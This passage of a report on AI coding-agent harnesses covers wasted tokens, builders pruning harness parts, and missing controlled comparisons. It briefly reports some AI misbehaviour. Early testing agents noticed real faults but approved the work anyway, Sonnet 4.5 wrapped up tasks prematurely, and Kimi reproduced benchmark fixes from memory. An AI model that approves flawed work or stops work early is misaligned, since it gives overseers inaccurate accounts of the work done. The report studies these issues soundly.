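| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | 7.88 | 8.85 | 5.39 | 22.12 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 11.41 | 7.91 | 3.43 | 22.75 |

The three models wasted about the same share in mini-SWE-agent, but Sonnet wasted three times as large a share there as in Claude Code. Much of this waste therefore depends on the harness. (A smaller share isn't necessarily less money, because Claude Code also sends far more fixed text with each request.)

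The records suggest that the model in mini-SWE-agent often rereads the code around an edit because it edits files with shell commands that can fail without any message. Claude Code's editing tool, by contrast, returns the changed lines. But Claude Code wastes tokens in a way mini-SWE-agent can't. Half of its repeated reading occurred when the main agent had to reopen code that a subagent had already explored, because the subagent had returned only a summary.

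Hu and colleagues then wrote a short set of general instructions against these habits. On new tasks, the instructions cut costs by 8 to 42 percent, depending on the set-up. The three habits had accounted for at most 23 percent of the cost, so the largest savings probably came partly from other changes in how the agents worked. Instructions that the agents derived from their own runs were too specific and saved at most 22 percent. A tool for searching code by its structure raised costs by up to 28 percent.

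In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition of waste. They had a model mark everything in a run that the agent could have left out without losing useful work. This came to about 18 percent of the output across six models. Most of it was detours, meaning exploration that seemed reasonable but led nowhere. An agent can't always avoid detours, since it may have to explore before it knows which path works.

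To test the labels, they deleted repetition and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning while the model worked. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 41 percent of the reasoning, and the model solved 89.5 percent of the tasks instead of 89.0. On MCP-Atlas, where an agent has to find the right tools among many unfamiliar ones, the deletions removed 46 percent, and the score fell from 65.0 to 62.3. Much of the remaining reasoning was useful, since deleting all the reasoning lowered the scores to 73.0 and 56.0.

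Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi in five harnesses and found that some of the waste came from software faults. OpenCode, OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a time limit that its software then rejected.

Other waste was about equally common in all five harnesses. On SWE-bench, Kimi often wrote out from memory what was supposedly the project's original fix, then abandoned it. It hardly ever did this on MCP-Atlas, so the behavior seems to depend on both the model and the task. It may also be rare on private code, which was not in the model's training data.

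The measure misses some kinds of waste. When the researchers cut off internet access, the agents wrote much more as they tried to install software they could not reach, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge considered many of the retries reasonable. Reasoning can also count as useful without affecting the result. Raising Kimi's effort from high to maximum did not measurably improve its success rate, and 81 percent of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same.

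### What builders removed

Developers' accounts can show why they changed a harness, which a benchmark score can't. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be near its context limit, so the company's harness for long tasks cleared the context and started a new agent with notes on the state of the work. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same harness, so the resets were no longer needed.

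In March 2026, Anthropic described how one of its engineers simplified a harness that builds whole applications from a short request. The engineer first removed many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer then removed them one at a time. Earlier versions had divided the work into one-feature stages, with tests agreed in advance. With Opus 4.6, the harness no longer needed these stages, and the model worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours.

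Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, for its newest models with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced a rule to write no comments in code by default with an instruction to match the surrounding code. It also removed examples of how to use tools, because they limited what the newer models tried.

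Some of the text was moved, not deleted. Instructions for reviewing code, for example, are now in a separate file that the model opens when it needs them. Older models still get the full prompt. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked the developers whether they could be sure that a prompt change improved the results. They said they did not have "complete confidence", although they run many tests.

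*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes similar changes between two systems for proving theorems. Danus ran on GPT-5.5 and gave each worker agent a small claim that took about ten minutes to prove. Its successor, Pharos, runs on GPT-6 Astra and gives each worker a harder claim that takes an hour or two. The developers also removed a stronger model that Danus had consulted every hour or two.

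### What they kept or added

Pharos keeps Danus's shared record of proved claims and its verifier, which starts with a fresh context for every claim. It adds a list of possible strategies and their status, so each worker needs to see only the part about its own strategy.

Anthropic's application builder kept its planner because, without one, the model started coding immediately and built fewer features. It also kept a separate agent that tests the program by clicking through it. In the music program, this agent found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The testing agent took several rounds of tuning, since early versions noticed real faults and then approved the work anyway. On tasks that Opus 4.6 already did reliably, the testing agent added cost without much benefit.

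OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* describes how a small team had Codex write every line of an internal product, about a million lines in five months. The team's single large instruction file left less room in the context for the task and soon went out of date, so they replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. To give the agent feedback, they also let it run the application, look at its screens and search its logs, and they added automatic checks whose error messages explain how to fix the fault.

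Some parts of a hand-built agent become more useful as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports BrowseComp results for agents that summarise their own context when it gets long. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 percent however large its summarising budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent with the same set-up. The newer models may also be better at searching, so better summaries probably explain only part of the difference.

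Because summaries can lose details, Anthropic's hosted agents also keep a complete log outside the context, which the harness can use to recover earlier events. They keep passwords and access keys where code written by the model can't reach them. This protection and asking the user to confirm actions that would be hard to undo are no less necessary with a more capable model.

### Missing comparisons

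Pan and colleagues found their participants through professional networks, an online course and events about agents. They left out systems that never reached a trial, so a team whose ten-step workflow failed early does not appear in the results. The survey can show that a design is common among agents in use, but not that it makes success more likely. Among respondents who had compared their agent with other ways of doing the job, 83 percent preferred the agent, as expected of people who had gone on to deploy one.

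Companies choose which projects to write about, and Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the models their posts describe. OpenAI's team estimates that building its product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison. The team also cautions that its results depend on the tools it built for this one repository.

In most deployments, nobody runs the model on the same job without the harness. The few comparisons that builders report are small and give the harness a much larger budget. Anthropic had Opus 4.5 build a program for making video games, once alone and once in the full harness. Only the program built in the harness let the user play a game, but it cost more than 20 times as much to build. Pharos took 20 hours with seven workers to prove a result in geometry that GPT-6 Astra Pro had not proved in a chat window,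 even when mathematicians gave it hints. Neither comparison shows what the model would have done alone with the same budget.

Accounts of builders removing parts from their agents have a similar gap, because builders usually remove a part when a new model arrives. To show that the new model needs the part less, they would have to run both the old and new models with and without it. Anthropic came close to doing this for context resets by trying both models in the same harness, but it published no scores for that comparison.

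Controlled experiments support several of the builders' choices. Brilliantov and colleagues also found that a strong model did better without an elaborate search around it, and other researchers found that examples can make newer models do worse. Experiments on feedback support keeping a tester that runs the program, since test results helped GPT-4 repair code much more than rereading did. The evidence on summarising context is mixed, since summarising lowered scores in NanoHarness. Automatic prompt search did well in some experiments, yet few production teams use it, perhaps because they want prompts they can understand and change quickly. Where a builder's explanation conflicts with a repeated ablation on similar tasks, the ablation is better evidence. But few experiments cover what happens when a provider replaces the model or when a codebase grows for months, so the builders' accounts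 are often the only evidence on those questions.
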